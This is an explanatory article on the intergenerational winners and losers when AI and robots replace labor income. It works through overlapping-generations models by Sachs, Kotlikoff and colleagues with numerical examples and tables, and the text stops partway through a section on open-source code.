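# Intergenerational winners and losers when AI replaces labor income

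## Generations, saving and the basic model

The intergenerational effects of automation are the gains and losses to people of different ages, and to people not yet born, when machines take over paid work. Economists usually expect a technology that raises output to raise living standards, at least for those who come later. But machines that replace labor can raise output while moving income from wages to the owners of capital. In some standard models, this can leave later cohorts (groups of people born in the same period, who work and retire together) poorer than they would have been without the technology. People in these models save out of their wages, so lower wages reduce saving and leave the next cohort less capital to work with. Nobody knows whether AI will replace labor income on that scale. In a July speech (Federal Reserve, 2026), Governor Michael Barr of the US central bank connected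 AI's effect on inequality with the expectation that children will be able to make better lives for themselves.

Age matters because people of different ages own different things. A 25-year-old's main asset is the ability to work for another forty years, while a 70-year-old has done most of their work and holds whatever wealth they saved from it. *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times*, an undated draft on the economist Jeffrey Sachs's website, starts from this difference: if robots raise profits and lower wages, they favor the old over both the young and all future generations, whose main asset will be their labor. Older owners of capital who are alive when the robots arrive certainly gain. The young could gain or lose, since their wages fall but their savings earn more. These are average effects. A retiree who owns nothing gains little from higher profits, and a 25-year-old with a large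 inheritance may gain a lot.

The same draft also describes a second effect, on saving. In the life-cycle theory that Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg developed in the 1950s, people save while they work and spend their savings in retirement. If households roughly follow this pattern, which is an empirical question, moving income from the young to the old moves it from savers to spenders and lowers the national saving rate.

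Recent US data give the premise some support but provide little evidence of AI's role. The labor share, the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation, was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947, according to *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, which slightly lowered an initial estimate of 52.9 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The figure covers nonfarm businesses, not the whole economy (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). In early 2000 it was 63.9 percent (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). A related series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026), shows a further fall in the third quarter at an annual rate of 2.9 percent, or roughly 0.4 of a percentage point within the quarter. By a Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits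 were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income that quarter, as Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports. The cause is in dispute. GDN Online attributes the decades-long decline to forces such as weaker unions and globalization, while S&P Global (2026) names technological change, and AI in particular, as a leading contributor since the pandemic. Barr, in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), saw "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, but also signs that AI may be replacing labor in some sectors, especially younger workers. AI may well account for some of the recent drop, but the decline began long before current systems existed, and an economy-wide ratio cannot separate AI's effect from other causes.

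Wages can rise even when the labor share falls, because the average wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per worker. If output per worker rises by 20 percent and the labor share drops from 60 to 55 percent, the average wage still rises by 10 percent. If the labor share drops to 45 percent instead, the average wage falls by 10 percent. The argument about later cohorts depends mainly on the level of wages, because young people save out of their wages.

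### The two-period model

Economists usually study this question with an overlapping-generations model, in which workers and retirees live at the same time and new cohorts replace old ones. Paul Samuelson proposed an early version in 1958. Peter Diamond added production and capital in 1965, in *National Debt in a Neoclassical Growth Model*, and later work on automation builds on that framework.

Everyone in the model lives for two periods of about thirty years each. The young work, spend part of their wage and save the rest. The old don't work, live on their savings and the returns on them, and leave no bequests. Their savings paid for the machines and buildings that the next generation of workers uses, so each period's saving becomes the next period's capital, and the economy has no other source of capital. Because all wages go to the young and all capital income goes to the old, the split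 of income between labor and capital is also the split between young and old.

In symbols, a person who is young in period $t$ earns a wage $w_t$, consumes $c_{1,t}$ when young and $c_{2,t+1}$ when old. The return on capital $R_{t+1}$ is what one unit of saving pays back a period later, including the original unit. Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda (2018), in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, use a logarithmic version of lifetime welfare:

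$$U_t = \varphi \ln c_{1,t} + (1-\varphi)\ln c_{2,t+1}, \qquad c_{2,t+1} = R_{t+1}\,(w_t - c_{1,t})$$

The number $\varphi$, between 0 and 1, is the weight people put on consumption while young. The logarithm means that each extra unit of consumption adds less welfare than the one before.

Saving one more unit costs the young person $\varphi / c_{1,t}$ in welfare now and brings $R_{t+1}(1-\varphi)/c_{2,t+1}$ later. The best plan makes the two equal. Combining that condition with the budget gives

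$$c_{1,t} = \varphi w_t, \qquad S_t = (1-\varphi)\,w_t, \qquad K_{t+1} = S_t$$

where $S_t$ is saving and $K_{t+1}$ is next period's capital. Saving is a fixed fraction of youth income, and the return on capital has dropped out. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, which is a reason to save more, but it also means that a smaller sum will pay for the same retirement, which is a reason to save less. With logarithmic utility these two effects cancel exactly. This is a convenient assumption and a strong one. If people responded to higher returns by saving more, some of the damage from lower wages would disappear.

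The model still needs a way to produce things. A common choice is the Cobb–Douglas production function. With the number of workers set at one, it reads

$$Y_t = A K_t^{\varepsilon}, \qquad w_t = (1-\varepsilon) A K_t^{\varepsilon}, \qquad R_t = \varepsilon A K_t^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

Here $Y_t$ is output, $A$ is the general level of technology and $\varepsilon$ is the share of output that goes to capital. Competition between firms sets the wage equal to the output one more worker would add, and the return on capital equal to the output one more unit of capital would add. Capital wears out completely within a period, which is more plausible when a period lasts thirty years.

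The arithmetic is simple when $\varphi = \tfrac12$, $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$ and $A = 40$. With 100 units of capital, output is 400. The young earn 200, consume 100 and save 100. The old receive the other 200, so their savings of 100 have doubled and $R$ is 2. Next period's capital is again 100, so the economy is in a steady state, where wages and capital settle if nothing else changes. An economy that starts elsewhere moves toward this state. If capital starts at 25, the following cohorts have 50, then about 71, 84 and 92. Wages rise from one cohort to the next because each cohort saves more than the one before it.

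Adding capital raises long-run consumption only up to the point where replacing the extra capital each period takes more output than it produces. With a constant workforce and capital that lasts one period, long-run consumption peaks where one more unit of capital adds exactly one unit of output, which economists call the golden rule. In the example, that happens at a capital stock of 400, where consumption is 400, compared with 300 at a stock of either 100 or 900. The example economy's steady state is a stock of 100, well below the golden-rule level, so losing capital would lower long-run consumption. Building up more capital would raise it, but only if some earlier cohort consumed less.

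Much of this depends on young and old being different people with separate budgets. Many growth models instead use a single household that lives forever and receives both wages and profits. Suppose 40 of the 400 units of income move from wages to profits. In the two-period model, the young now earn 160 and save 80, so next period's capital drops from 100 to 80. The household that lives forever still receives 400 in total, so the shift gives it no reason to save less.

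The return $R$ does affect that household. If it values consumption next period at a fraction $\beta$ of consumption today, and again has logarithmic utility, its consumption grows by the factor $\beta R$ each period. Its consumption is therefore constant only when $R = 1/\beta$, whatever the labor share. A technology that raised the return above that level would make the household accumulate more capital. Sachs and colleagues choose overlapping generations because a change in labor's share has important effects on saving when the people who earn wages and the people who earn capital income consume different fractions of their income. Real economies fall between the two models, since some owners of capital save heavily and some parents leave bequests.

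### Lifetime welfare and technical change

A cohort that loses as workers may gain as retirees, so a snapshot of wages is not enough to tell whether it comes out ahead. Putting the best consumption plan back into the welfare function, and leaving out constants, gives

$$U_t = \ln w_t + (1-\varphi)\ln R_{t+1}$$

The wage counts in full because it pays for consumption in both periods of life, while the return counts only with the weight $\varphi$ that people give to old age. With $\varphi = \tfrac12$, a cohort whose wage falls by 10 percent needs a return about 23 percent higher to break even. More impatient people need a larger rise.

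Units of $U$ mean nothing on their own, so economists convert them into a consumption-equivalent change: the percentage change in consumption throughout life that would alter welfare by the same amount. Multiplying consumption in both periods by $1+\lambda$ adds $\ln(1+\lambda)$ to lifetime welfare, so a welfare change of $\Delta U$ corresponds to

$$\lambda = e^{\Delta U} - 1$$

A fall of 0.1 in $U$ is as bad as losing about 9.5 percent of consumption in every period of life. The comparison is between the same cohort with and without the new technology, so a cohort can be richer than its parents and still be worse off because of the technology.

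An ordinary improvement in technology benefits every generation in this model, and later cohorts gain more. If $A$ rises by 10 percent, from 40 to 44, in an economy at its steady state, people who are already old get 10 percent more to spend in retirement, worth about 4.9 percent of lifetime consumption. Those who are young at the time earn 10 percent more, save 10 percent more and later receive a somewhat higher return, for a consumption-equivalent gain of about 12.7 percent. Capital then keeps building up, and the gain approaches 21 percent for distant cohorts.

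This is because the improvement raises wages and the return on capital together, leaving the labor share unchanged. Whether a technology can change the labor share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another when relative prices change. If labor becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to capital and firms respond by using 10 percent more capital per worker, the elasticity is 1. Cobb–Douglas production always has an elasticity of 1, so the change in quantities exactly offsets the change in prices, and labor's share stays at $1-\varepsilon$ however much capital there is. Accumulating capital raises capital's share of income when the elasticity is above 1 and labor's share when it is below 1.

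Even with an elasticity above 1, more ordinary capital still raises the wage in this sort of model, because each worker has more of it to work with. For a better technology to lower wages, something has to draw capital away from workers or do their work without them. Sachs and colleagues therefore add a second kind of firm, which uses robots and no labor. Savers can then invest in either machines that people operate or robots, whichever pays more.

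## How falling wages can reduce saving and capital

A cohort that earns less can save less and leave less capital to the next cohort, which then also earns and saves less. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) models this cycle over two periods, and Sachs and other co-authors added robots three years later.

### Machines that replace unskilled young workers

Everyone in the 2012 model starts out unskilled. Young people work for a wage, consume part of it, and invest the rest in machines and skills. When old, they live on what their machines and skills earn. Skilled workers and owners of capital are therefore the same people, and they are all old. The age divide is less sharp in real economies, but Sachs and Kotlikoff point out that skilled workers tend to be older because skills take time to acquire, and that older people also own most of the machines.

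As evidence, Sachs and Kotlikoff compare median incomes by age in US census data. Men aged 45–54 had 4 percent more income than men aged 25–34 in 1950, 11 percent more in 1970 and 41 percent more in 2011. The figures for women fit less well. The older group went from 8 percent less than the younger in 1950 to 15 percent more in 1970, but the gap then narrowed slightly, to 11 percent. Sachs and Kotlikoff also name competition from low-wage countries as a cause of low pay for unskilled workers, so the data for men are at most consistent with their explanation.

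Production takes two stages. Machines $M$ and unskilled labor $L$ make an intermediate product $N$, and skilled labor $H$ turns that product into final output $Q$:

$$Q = Q\,[\,N(uM, L),\, H\,]$$

The number $u$ is the efficiency of machines. When it rises, the unskilled wage feels two opposite effects. Each unskilled worker can now add more to the intermediate product, because there is more machine power to work with. But there is also more of that product for the same number of skilled workers to use, so each unit of it is worth less. Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and unskilled labor, $\sigma_{ML}$, on the elasticity between the intermediate product and skilled labor, $\sigma_{NH}$, and on the share of output that goes to skilled labor, $s_H$. For each 1 percent increase in $N$, the wage changes by

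$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{ML}} - \frac{s_H}{\sigma_{NH}} \ \text{percent, so it falls when} \quad \sigma_{ML} > \frac{\sigma_{NH}}{s_H}$$

If $\sigma_{NH}$ is 1 and skilled labor receives half of output, better machines lower the wage only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and unskilled workers is above 2. If the two elasticities are equal, as in Cobb–Douglas production, better machines always raise the wage because $s_H$ is less than 1.

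To illustrate the damage, Sachs and Kotlikoff make machines and unskilled workers perfect substitutes, so that $N = L + uM$ and $Q = A N^a H^{1-a}$. Savers who foresee the returns buy machines and skills until both pay the same. A machine does the work of $u$ unskilled workers, so its return is $u$ times the wage. Setting that equal to the return on skills gives

$$\frac{N}{H} = \frac{ua}{1-a}, \qquad w = aA\left(\frac{1-a}{au}\right)^{1-a}, \qquad R = uw$$

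A 1 percent rise in $u$ thus lowers the wage by about $1-a$ percent and raises the return by about $a$ percent. Since the return counts in lifetime welfare only with the weight $1-\varphi$, later cohorts lose when

$$1-a > (1-\varphi)\,a$$

Sachs and Kotlikoff set $a$ and $\varphi$ at one half and raise $u$ from 1 to 10. The condition holds (0.5 against 0.25), and the formulas imply that later cohorts earn 68 percent less when young, a loss worth about 44 percent of lifetime consumption. The figures in the paper's table do not follow from its stated parameters, but wages and welfare fall there too. Everyone loses except the cohort that is old when the machines improve. If savers expect the improvement, they buy machines instead of skills beforehand, and the full wage drop comes at once. If they don't, the drop is spread over two cohorts.

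With $\varphi$ at one half, later cohorts lose only if $a$ is below two thirds. *Automation and Welfare*, an IMF working paper by Ghazanchyan, Goumilevski and Mourmouras (2024), rebuilds the model with $a = 0.74$ and a 35 percent improvement in machines. The unskilled wage falls from 2.82 to 2.61. But because $a$ is above two thirds, the formulas imply that later cohorts gain about 3 percent, and the paper reports higher utility from the fourth generation on. A lower wage alone is therefore not enough to make a cohort worse off. The paper attributes the pessimistic result to the assumptions that machines are very good substitutes for unskilled labor throughout the economy and that parents leave nothing to their children.

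### Robots and the wage

Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, leave out skills. In their model, robots and the machines that people operate produce the same good. With one unit of labor and the general level of technology set at 1,

$$Y_t = M_t^{\varepsilon} + \Theta_t Z_t, \qquad K_t = M_t + Z_t$$

where $M_t$ is now the stock of machines that people operate, $Z_t$ is the stock of robots, $\varepsilon$ is capital's share in labor-using production, and $\Theta_t$ is robot productivity, the output of one unit of capital in the form of robots.

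A robot needs no worker, so the thousandth robot produces as much as the first and the return on robots is always $\Theta$. The return on machines falls as savers buy more of them, because the same workers have to operate them all. Savers buy machines until their return has come down to $\Theta$ and put everything else into robots. That determines the number of machines and with it the wage:

$$\varepsilon M^{\varepsilon-1} = \Theta \;\Rightarrow\; M = \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\Theta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}, \qquad w = (1-\varepsilon)M^{\varepsilon} = (1-\varepsilon)\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\Theta}\right)^{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

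A rise in $\Theta$ lowers the wage because savers move money out of machines, which leaves each worker with less equipment. If the stock of machines stayed the same, better robots would not change the wage. Workers don't lose customers to robots here, since everything the economy makes sells at the same price.

Putting the wage and the return into the formula for lifetime welfare, and again leaving out constants, gives

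$$U_t = -\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\ln\Theta_t + (1-\varphi)\ln\Theta_{t+1}$$

People who are young just before robots improve earn the old wage and the new return, so they always gain. Everyone born later gets the lower wage together with the higher return. After a permanent improvement, those later cohorts lose when

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} > 1-\varphi$$

The right-hand side is the share of wages that people save. If capital's share is one third, the left-hand side is one half, so later cohorts lose unless people save more than half of what they earn when young. People who care equally about both periods of life save exactly half, so later cohorts break even. If people put more weight on their working years, they save less and later cohorts lose. The threshold falls to one third if capital's share is one quarter, but if capital's share is one half, no saving share is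 high enough.

### The running example

Suppose that capital's share in labor-using production is one third, that the young save 30 percent of their wages, and that robot productivity doubles permanently from 2 to 4. The government does nothing, and savers know beforehand that the robots will improve. Over thirty years, a return of 2 amounts to about 2.3 percent a year, and a return of 4 to about 4.7 percent. Savers would not buy robots if robot productivity were below about 1.67.

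| | Before | First period with better robots | Every later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that people operate | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Robots | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.034 |
| All capital | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.058 |
| Wage | 0.272 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Saving by the young | 0.082 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Income of the old | 0.163 | 0.327 | 0.231 |
| Output | 0.435 | 0.519 | 0.423 |

In the first period, the economy still has the capital that the previous cohort saved from higher wages. Most of it is now in robots, each twice as productive as before, and output rises by 19 percent. The old receive double what they would have had. The young earn and save 29 percent less, so the next period begins with 29 percent less capital. Output then falls to 3 percent below its original level and stays there.

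The cohort that retires as the robots improve gets twice the return on its savings, which raises its welfare by a factor of $2^{0.3}$, or 23 percent in consumption-equivalent terms. Every later cohort's welfare changes by a factor of $2^{0.3-0.5}$, a loss of 13 percent. Sachs and colleagues show that the government could leave every cohort better off than without the improvement by taxing retirees' capital income and paying the proceeds to the young. Sachs and Kotlikoff get a similar result with government-owned machines.

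The 19 percent jump in output depends on savers buying the right mix of capital in advance. If the improvement surprises them and they cannot convert machines into robots, output rises by only 6 percent in the first period and wages don't fall yet. Retirees in that period gain about 5 percent. The 23 percent windfall goes to the people who are young at the time, because they still earn the old wage and can invest their savings in the better robots. The economy eventually reaches the same state as it would if savers had anticipated the improvement, so the surprise delays the losses by one cohort but doesn't reduce them.

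Output is a poor guide to how later cohorts fare. Long-run output is 3 percent lower than before the robots improved, but total consumption is 3 percent higher because the economy sets aside less to replace its smaller capital stock. Each later cohort consumes 29 percent less when young and 41 percent more when old. This leaves them worse off overall, because they put a weight of 0.7 on their younger years. If robot productivity had risen to 6 instead of 4, long-run output would have been 1 percent higher than before the improvement, but later cohorts would still have been 20 percent worse off.

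### How lower saving affects the next cohort

In the running example, lower saving reduces capital and output but, unlike in the loop, does not reduce the next cohort's wage. The wage falls once, when savers switch from machines to robots, and then stays constant. As Sachs and colleagues explain in the 2018 version, the wage in this model does not depend on the capital stock. Robots determine the return, the return determines how many machines are worth having, and the number of machines determines the wage. When saving falls, the economy has fewer robots but the same number of machines.

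Later cohorts would therefore lose 13 percent even if someone else, such as a foreign investor, kept the capital stock at its original level. Output would stay at 0.519, but the income from the additional robots would go to their owner. The same holds in Sachs and Kotlikoff's illustration once savers have adjusted, because the wage there depends on how efficient machines are, not on how much people save.

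Lower saving by one cohort reduces the next cohort's wage only if additional capital makes workers more productive. *Robots Are Us*, a 2015 paper by Benzell, Kotlikoff, LaGarda and Sachs, presents a model with this property. Alex Imas describes and criticizes the model in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* Programmers in the model write code that firms combine with physical capital. When code lasts longer, old code competes with new programmers and eventually lowers their pay. People then save less, capital becomes scarce relative to code, and wages fall again. If the young save 20 percent of their income, a large improvement in the durability of code first raises national income by 7.8 percent and then leaves it 4.2 percent below its starting point. The capital stock falls by 65 percent, wages by 25 percent and long-run welfare by 16.5 percent. With a saving rate of 85 percent,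 the same improvement makes later cohorts permanently better off.

Saving also protects wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where machines take over work task by task. Accumulating capital raises wages in the short run, while automating more tasks can lower them, so the outcome depends on which happens faster. To keep wages from falling, the economy has to save a larger share of output when automation is faster, when it covers more tasks, or when displacement is large relative to the gain in productivity. A fall in saving while automation is advancing would therefore hurt workers directly. The harm from the saving loop depends on what an additional dollar of saving buys. Lower saving reduces the next cohort's wages if that dollar would have bought equipment for people to use, but the main loss is capital income if it would have bought robots.

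Imas doubts that output would shrink. Each period in these models lasts decades, so governments, pension funds and households would have a long time to respond to a shortage of capital. Work that machines cannot do could also expand to employ displaced workers. These are good reasons to doubt a fall in GDP, but most of the 13 percent loss in the running example would remain if output recovered while wages stayed low. Imas makes the related point that welfare can fall even while the economy grows.

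### If people save more when returns rise

Logarithmic utility fixes the saving share. Suppose instead that a 1 percent higher return leads people to raise their consumption in old age by $\eta$ percent relative to their consumption when young. The share of wages they save, $s$, then satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \left(\frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi}\right)^{\eta} R^{\,\eta-1}$$

When $\eta = 1$, $s$ does not depend on the return and equals $1-\varphi$, as before. A higher return raises saving when $\eta$ is above 1 and lowers it when $\eta$ is below 1. The table repeats the running example for different values of $\eta$, with $\varphi$ chosen each time so that people save 30 percent before the robots improve. All changes are long-run changes from the original steady state.

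| $\eta$ | New saving share | Capital | Output | Welfare of later cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | −45% | −15% | −15% |
| 1 | 30% | −29% | −3% | −13% |
| 1.5 | 38% | −11% | +11% | −11% |
| 2 | 46% | +9% | +26% | −8% |

A moderate saving response is enough to turn the long-run fall in output into a rise. The welfare loss is much harder to remove, because the wage is 29 percent lower in every row. People who are more willing to wait gain more from the higher return, but to break even they would have to raise their saving share from 30 percent to about 70 percent of a smaller wage. The saving response would help later cohorts more in a model where additional capital raises wages.

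The other strong assumption about saving is that all of it comes from wages. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, assumes nearly the opposite, that AI moves income toward owners who save a great deal, which can increase the capital stock. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, cite Sachs and Kotlikoff on how displacement can weaken capital formation, and then ask when automation could continue without workers' saving. They call this point breakaway, which an economy reaches when saving from capital and AI income is enough to maintain and keep extending the automated system. The economy in the two-period model can never reach breakaway, because people who receive capital income save none of it.

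### How closely machines replace labor

Robots that produce the same good without any workers are an extreme case. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) studies a milder one, in which AI capital is an imperfect substitute for labor and both are used with ordinary physical capital. In this model, more AI lowers the wage only if the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI exceeds $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is physical capital's share of output. If that share is one third, the elasticity must exceed 3.

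This is Sachs and Kotlikoff's wage condition, except that physical capital rather than skilled labor becomes relatively scarce, and the elasticity in the second stage of production is 1. Edhan and Hellman find the same threshold for the effect of additional AI on labor income. In all three separately built models, AI has to replace people quite easily before more of it reduces their pay, at least while the amount of other capital stays the same.

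Yango considers an elasticity above the threshold empirically implausible, and existing estimates are far lower. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites work by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval that puts the elasticity between capital and labor in the United States at 0.5 to 0.7, but notes that these figures are for traditional capital, not AI capital. Most of the machines in such estimates needed people to run them. The elasticity might be much higher for an AI system that can do a whole job, but past factory data cannot show how high.

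The threshold also leaves out the mechanism that lowers wages in the running example, where savers stop replacing the machines that people use. That mechanism operates only if robots are good enough to attract savings away from other equipment and total savings are limited. Cheaper equipment would counteract it. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, show that under plausible assumptions new technology raises average wages if the prices of investment goods fall relative to those of consumer goods, a condition they find the data support. The one-sector model rules out this change in relative prices because it uses a single good for both investment and consumption. Adding a second good that only people can make can also cause wages to rise instead of fall.

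### Capital from abroad

The analysis so far assumes that each country funds its capital from its own saving. Yango assumes a closed economy to separate the effects of AI and aging from those of international capital flows. But a country that can borrow abroad does not need its own young people to fund all its capital. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) uses an overlapping-generations model of a small open economy, one too small to affect the world return on capital. In such an economy, a fall in domestic saving mostly changes who owns the capital and receives its income.

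Letting capital cross borders doesn't necessarily protect wages, however. The wage formula above still holds for a country without robots, with the world return in place of $\Theta$. Suppose robots elsewhere raise that return from 2 to 4. Savers then withdraw money from the country until its remaining machines also earn 4, and its wages fall by 29 percent, just as if the robots had been installed at home. Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, find that capital similarly moves toward countries with better technology in a much more detailed model of the world economy. With transformative AI, which they define as growth in capital's share ten times faster than in the recent past, their model gives the United States 25.3 percent of world output in 2100 and China 16.9 percent.

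The world as a whole cannot borrow, so the outcome depends heavily on how much AI would raise returns everywhere. The running example requires an increase of about 2.4 percentage points a year. *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* (Benzell, Ye and colleagues, 2021) models automation in 17 regions and finds only a small effect on world interest rates, although inequality rises considerably both within and between regions. The automation it models favors capital and highly skilled workers, which is a weaker shock than robots that need no workers. If the return in the running example rose by only half a percentage point a year, wages would fall by 7 percent and later cohorts would lose about 3 percent.

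## When better machines raise wages instead

In the running example, robots make the same good as workers, so machines compete with workers in everything they sell. In the second half of their 2015 paper, Sachs and colleagues add a good that only people can make, such as a personal service that depends on human contact, or some kinds of art. Better robots can then raise wages, because they make retirees richer and retirees spend part of the extra money on human work.

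### A good that robots cannot make

The economy now has two sectors. The automatable sector uses either robots alone or workers with machines to produce a good that people can consume or invest. The human-made sector uses workers with machines to produce a good that people can only consume. When production uses labor, capital's share is $\varepsilon$ in the automatable sector and $\alpha$ in the human-made sector. Households always spend a fraction $\beta$ of their consumption budget on the automatable good and the rest on the human-made good.

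The outcome depends on robot productivity $\Theta$ and on how much capital the economy has. If capital is scarce, machines that people operate yield a higher return than $\Theta$, so nobody buys robots and the economy behaves like an ordinary two-period model.

With more capital, the economy enters a mixed phase, in which robots and workers both produce the automatable good. Workers can move freely between sectors, so the wage in the automatable sector sets the wage everywhere. Better robots still lower it, for the same reason as before. A permanent improvement harms later cohorts when

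$$\frac{\beta\varepsilon + (1-\beta)\alpha}{1-\varepsilon} > 1-\varphi$$

The numerator is the average capital share of the two goods, weighted by spending. If both shares are one third, the condition is the same as in the one-sector case, and later cohorts in the running example still lose 13 percent. But if the human-made good takes half of spending and needs no machines, the left-hand side falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and later cohorts gain about 3.5 percent. Their wage still drops by 29 percent in terms of automatable goods, but the price of human-made goods drops just as much, since labor is their only cost.

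The third phase begins when the human-made sector employs everyone and only robots produce the automatable good. Wages now depend on what customers will pay for human work. Let $h=(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$ be the part of each dollar of consumer spending that ends up as wages. The young spend $\varphi w_t$ and the old spend everything they have, $\Theta K_t$, so

$$w_t = h\,(\varphi w_t + \Theta K_t) \;\Rightarrow\; w_t = \frac{h\,\Theta K_t}{1-h\varphi}, \qquad \frac{K_{t+1}}{K_t} = \frac{h\,(1-\varphi)\,\Theta}{1-h\varphi}$$

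Better robots raise retirees' income, and retirees want more human-made goods. The sector that makes those goods has no more workers to hire, and savers are putting more of their money into robots, so the price of human-made goods rises. Firms bid up the wage. The young then save more, which gives the next generation of retirees even more to spend. If the ratio on the right is above 1, capital and wages grow without limit from one generation to the next. If it is below 1, capital shrinks until some workers go back to making the automatable good.

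A higher saving rate and a larger share of spending on human work both raise this growth ratio. Higher productivity in the human-made sector does not affect it. If musicians could give twice as many concerts, the price of a concert would fall by half and their pay would stay the same.

### Small improvements and large ones

Suppose people in the running example spend half their budget on human-made goods, with a capital share of one third in both sectors. Wages and capital before the improvement are the same as in the original example. The growth ratio exceeds 1 when robot productivity is above 7.67, or a return of about 7 percent a year. The table shows the change in lifetime welfare compared with leaving robot productivity at 2.

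| Robot productivity rises from 2 to | Growth ratio with robots only | People who are young when robots improve | Later cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.52 | −13% | −13% |
| 7 | 0.91 | +12% | Falling to −22% |
| 8 | 1.04 | +23% | Rising about 3% per generation |
| 10 | 1.30 | +44% | Rising about 19% per generation |

With a robot productivity of 7, the economy has enough capital saved from earlier, higher wages to support strong demand for human work at first. But each generation saves 9 percent less than the one before, and after six generations the economy is back in the mixed phase. The lasting losses are largest, at about 24 percent, just below the productivity threshold for permanent growth.

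Even above the threshold, wages take time to catch up with prices. When productivity rises to 10, the wage immediately buys 30 percent more automatable goods, but human-made goods cost twice as much. The first cohort's wage buys about 9 percent less overall, so that cohort gains only from the higher return on savings. The next cohort's wage buys about 9 percent more than before the improvement. At a productivity of 8, the wage takes about seven generations to recover its purchasing power.

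Sachs and colleagues call the pattern a "noisy U". In their simulation, robots improve four times, five generations apart. Welfare falls after the early improvements and rises without limit after the last. Part of the noise comes from the windfall that each improvement brings to people about to retire. After the third improvement, the simulated economy also swings between mixed and robots-only production, and wages are low whenever robots make all of the automatable good. The model's assumptions appear to rule out these swings, because firms in the automatable sector would hire people again as soon as wages fell low enough, but the U shape does not depend on the swings.

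The threshold depends on the share of spending that goes to human-made goods. It falls from 7.67 to 4.8 if that share is 70 percent and rises to 14.3 if it is 30 percent. The model holds spending shares fixed, and Sachs and colleagues say they have no strong intuition about whether technology will shift demand toward or away from labor-intensive goods.

An experiment with games gives some reason to doubt that consumers will pay more for human-made work. In *Creative destruction* (2026), games made entirely by AI outperformed those of amateur and professional designers, even when consumers knew which were which. A human-made label did not raise what consumers would pay, and neither did telling them the money would go to the designer. Games are an unfavorable test for human producers, though, because the player never meets the designer. Demand for human nurses or live performers may hold up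 better, but the experiment did not test this.

### When old code competes with new programmers

Robots in the two-sector model improve for no stated reason. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), in *Robots Are Us*, make technology something that people produce and sell. Their economy has programmers and service workers. Firms combine code with capital to make an automatable good, which the model calls corn. Service workers and the remaining programmers provide human services, which it calls prayer. The stock of code $B_t$ develops as

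$$B_t = \delta B_{t-1} + zP_t$$

where $P_t$ is the number of people writing code, $z$ is how much each of them writes and $\delta$ is the fraction of old code that still works a generation later. A programmer earns money by renting out new code now and by selling the right to use it in the future.

The main simulation raises $\delta$ from 0 to 0.7, so code loses about 1 percent of its usefulness a year. The right to use code in the future now has value, so pay jumps by 7.6 percent and people move into programming. Those who are young at the time gain 14.2 percent in lifetime welfare. But the code they write is still there when the next generation starts work. Eventually firms need programmers only to replace code that wears out, and the others return to services, where their arrival pushes down prices and pay. Labor's share of income rises from 75 to 75.7 percent in the boom and then falls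 to 57.5 percent.

Capital shrinks both because people save less and because they spend part of their savings on rights to existing code, which leaves less for new equipment. The return on capital more than doubles as equipment becomes scarce, but with a saving rate of 20 percent, the higher return does not make up for the lower pay.

A milder set of simulations shows which assumptions matter most. In the baseline, half of old code survives each generation, people save half of their income, and half of consumer spending goes to services. Each of the other rows changes one assumption, and all figures are long-run changes.

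| Assumption | Programmers' welfare | Service workers' welfare | National income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −1% | +19% | +8% |
| People save 10% | −22% | +1% | −4% |
| People save 90% | +11% | +27% | +16% |
| Services take 25% of spending | −17% | +19% | −2% |
| Services take 75% of spending | +7% | +13% | +10% |
| Capital replaces code less easily | −9% | +14% | +2% |

Saving has the largest effect on programmers. It also matters in the main simulation, where a saving rate of 85 percent turns the long-run loss of national income into a gain of 16.8 percent. Wages still end up 2.2 percent lower, so later cohorts gain through their savings rather than their pay.

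If code and capital were perfect substitutes, the bust would disappear. New code would be equally useful however much old code firms already had, so programmers' pay would hold up. An increase in $z$ also helps everyone, because it makes living programmers more productive without making old code last longer.

Wages also depend on demand for human work. In one simulation, people save 70 percent of their income and service workers need programmers to work alongside them. Programmers' pay first jumps by 26 percent but ends up 18 percent lower, while service workers' pay ends up 11 percent higher. National income rises. But if people also cut the share of their spending on services from a half to a quarter, national income falls by 30 percent in the long run. More programmers write code, the stock of old code grows faster, and service prices no longer rise enough to support wages.

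The evidence for the whole mechanism is mixed. Benzell and colleagues point to the falling labor share and the growing value of software, which other theories can also explain. A shortage of capital should raise interest rates, but they acknowledge that real rates had fallen steadily since the mid-1980s. They suggest that another scarce input, not included in the model, may have held rates down.

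### Why open source can make things worse

In the 2017 version of the paper, Benzell and colleagues say that requiring code to be open source can make matters worse, even though it makes code free. To study this policy, they let many firms use the same code at once and let new firms enter by paying a fixed cost each period.

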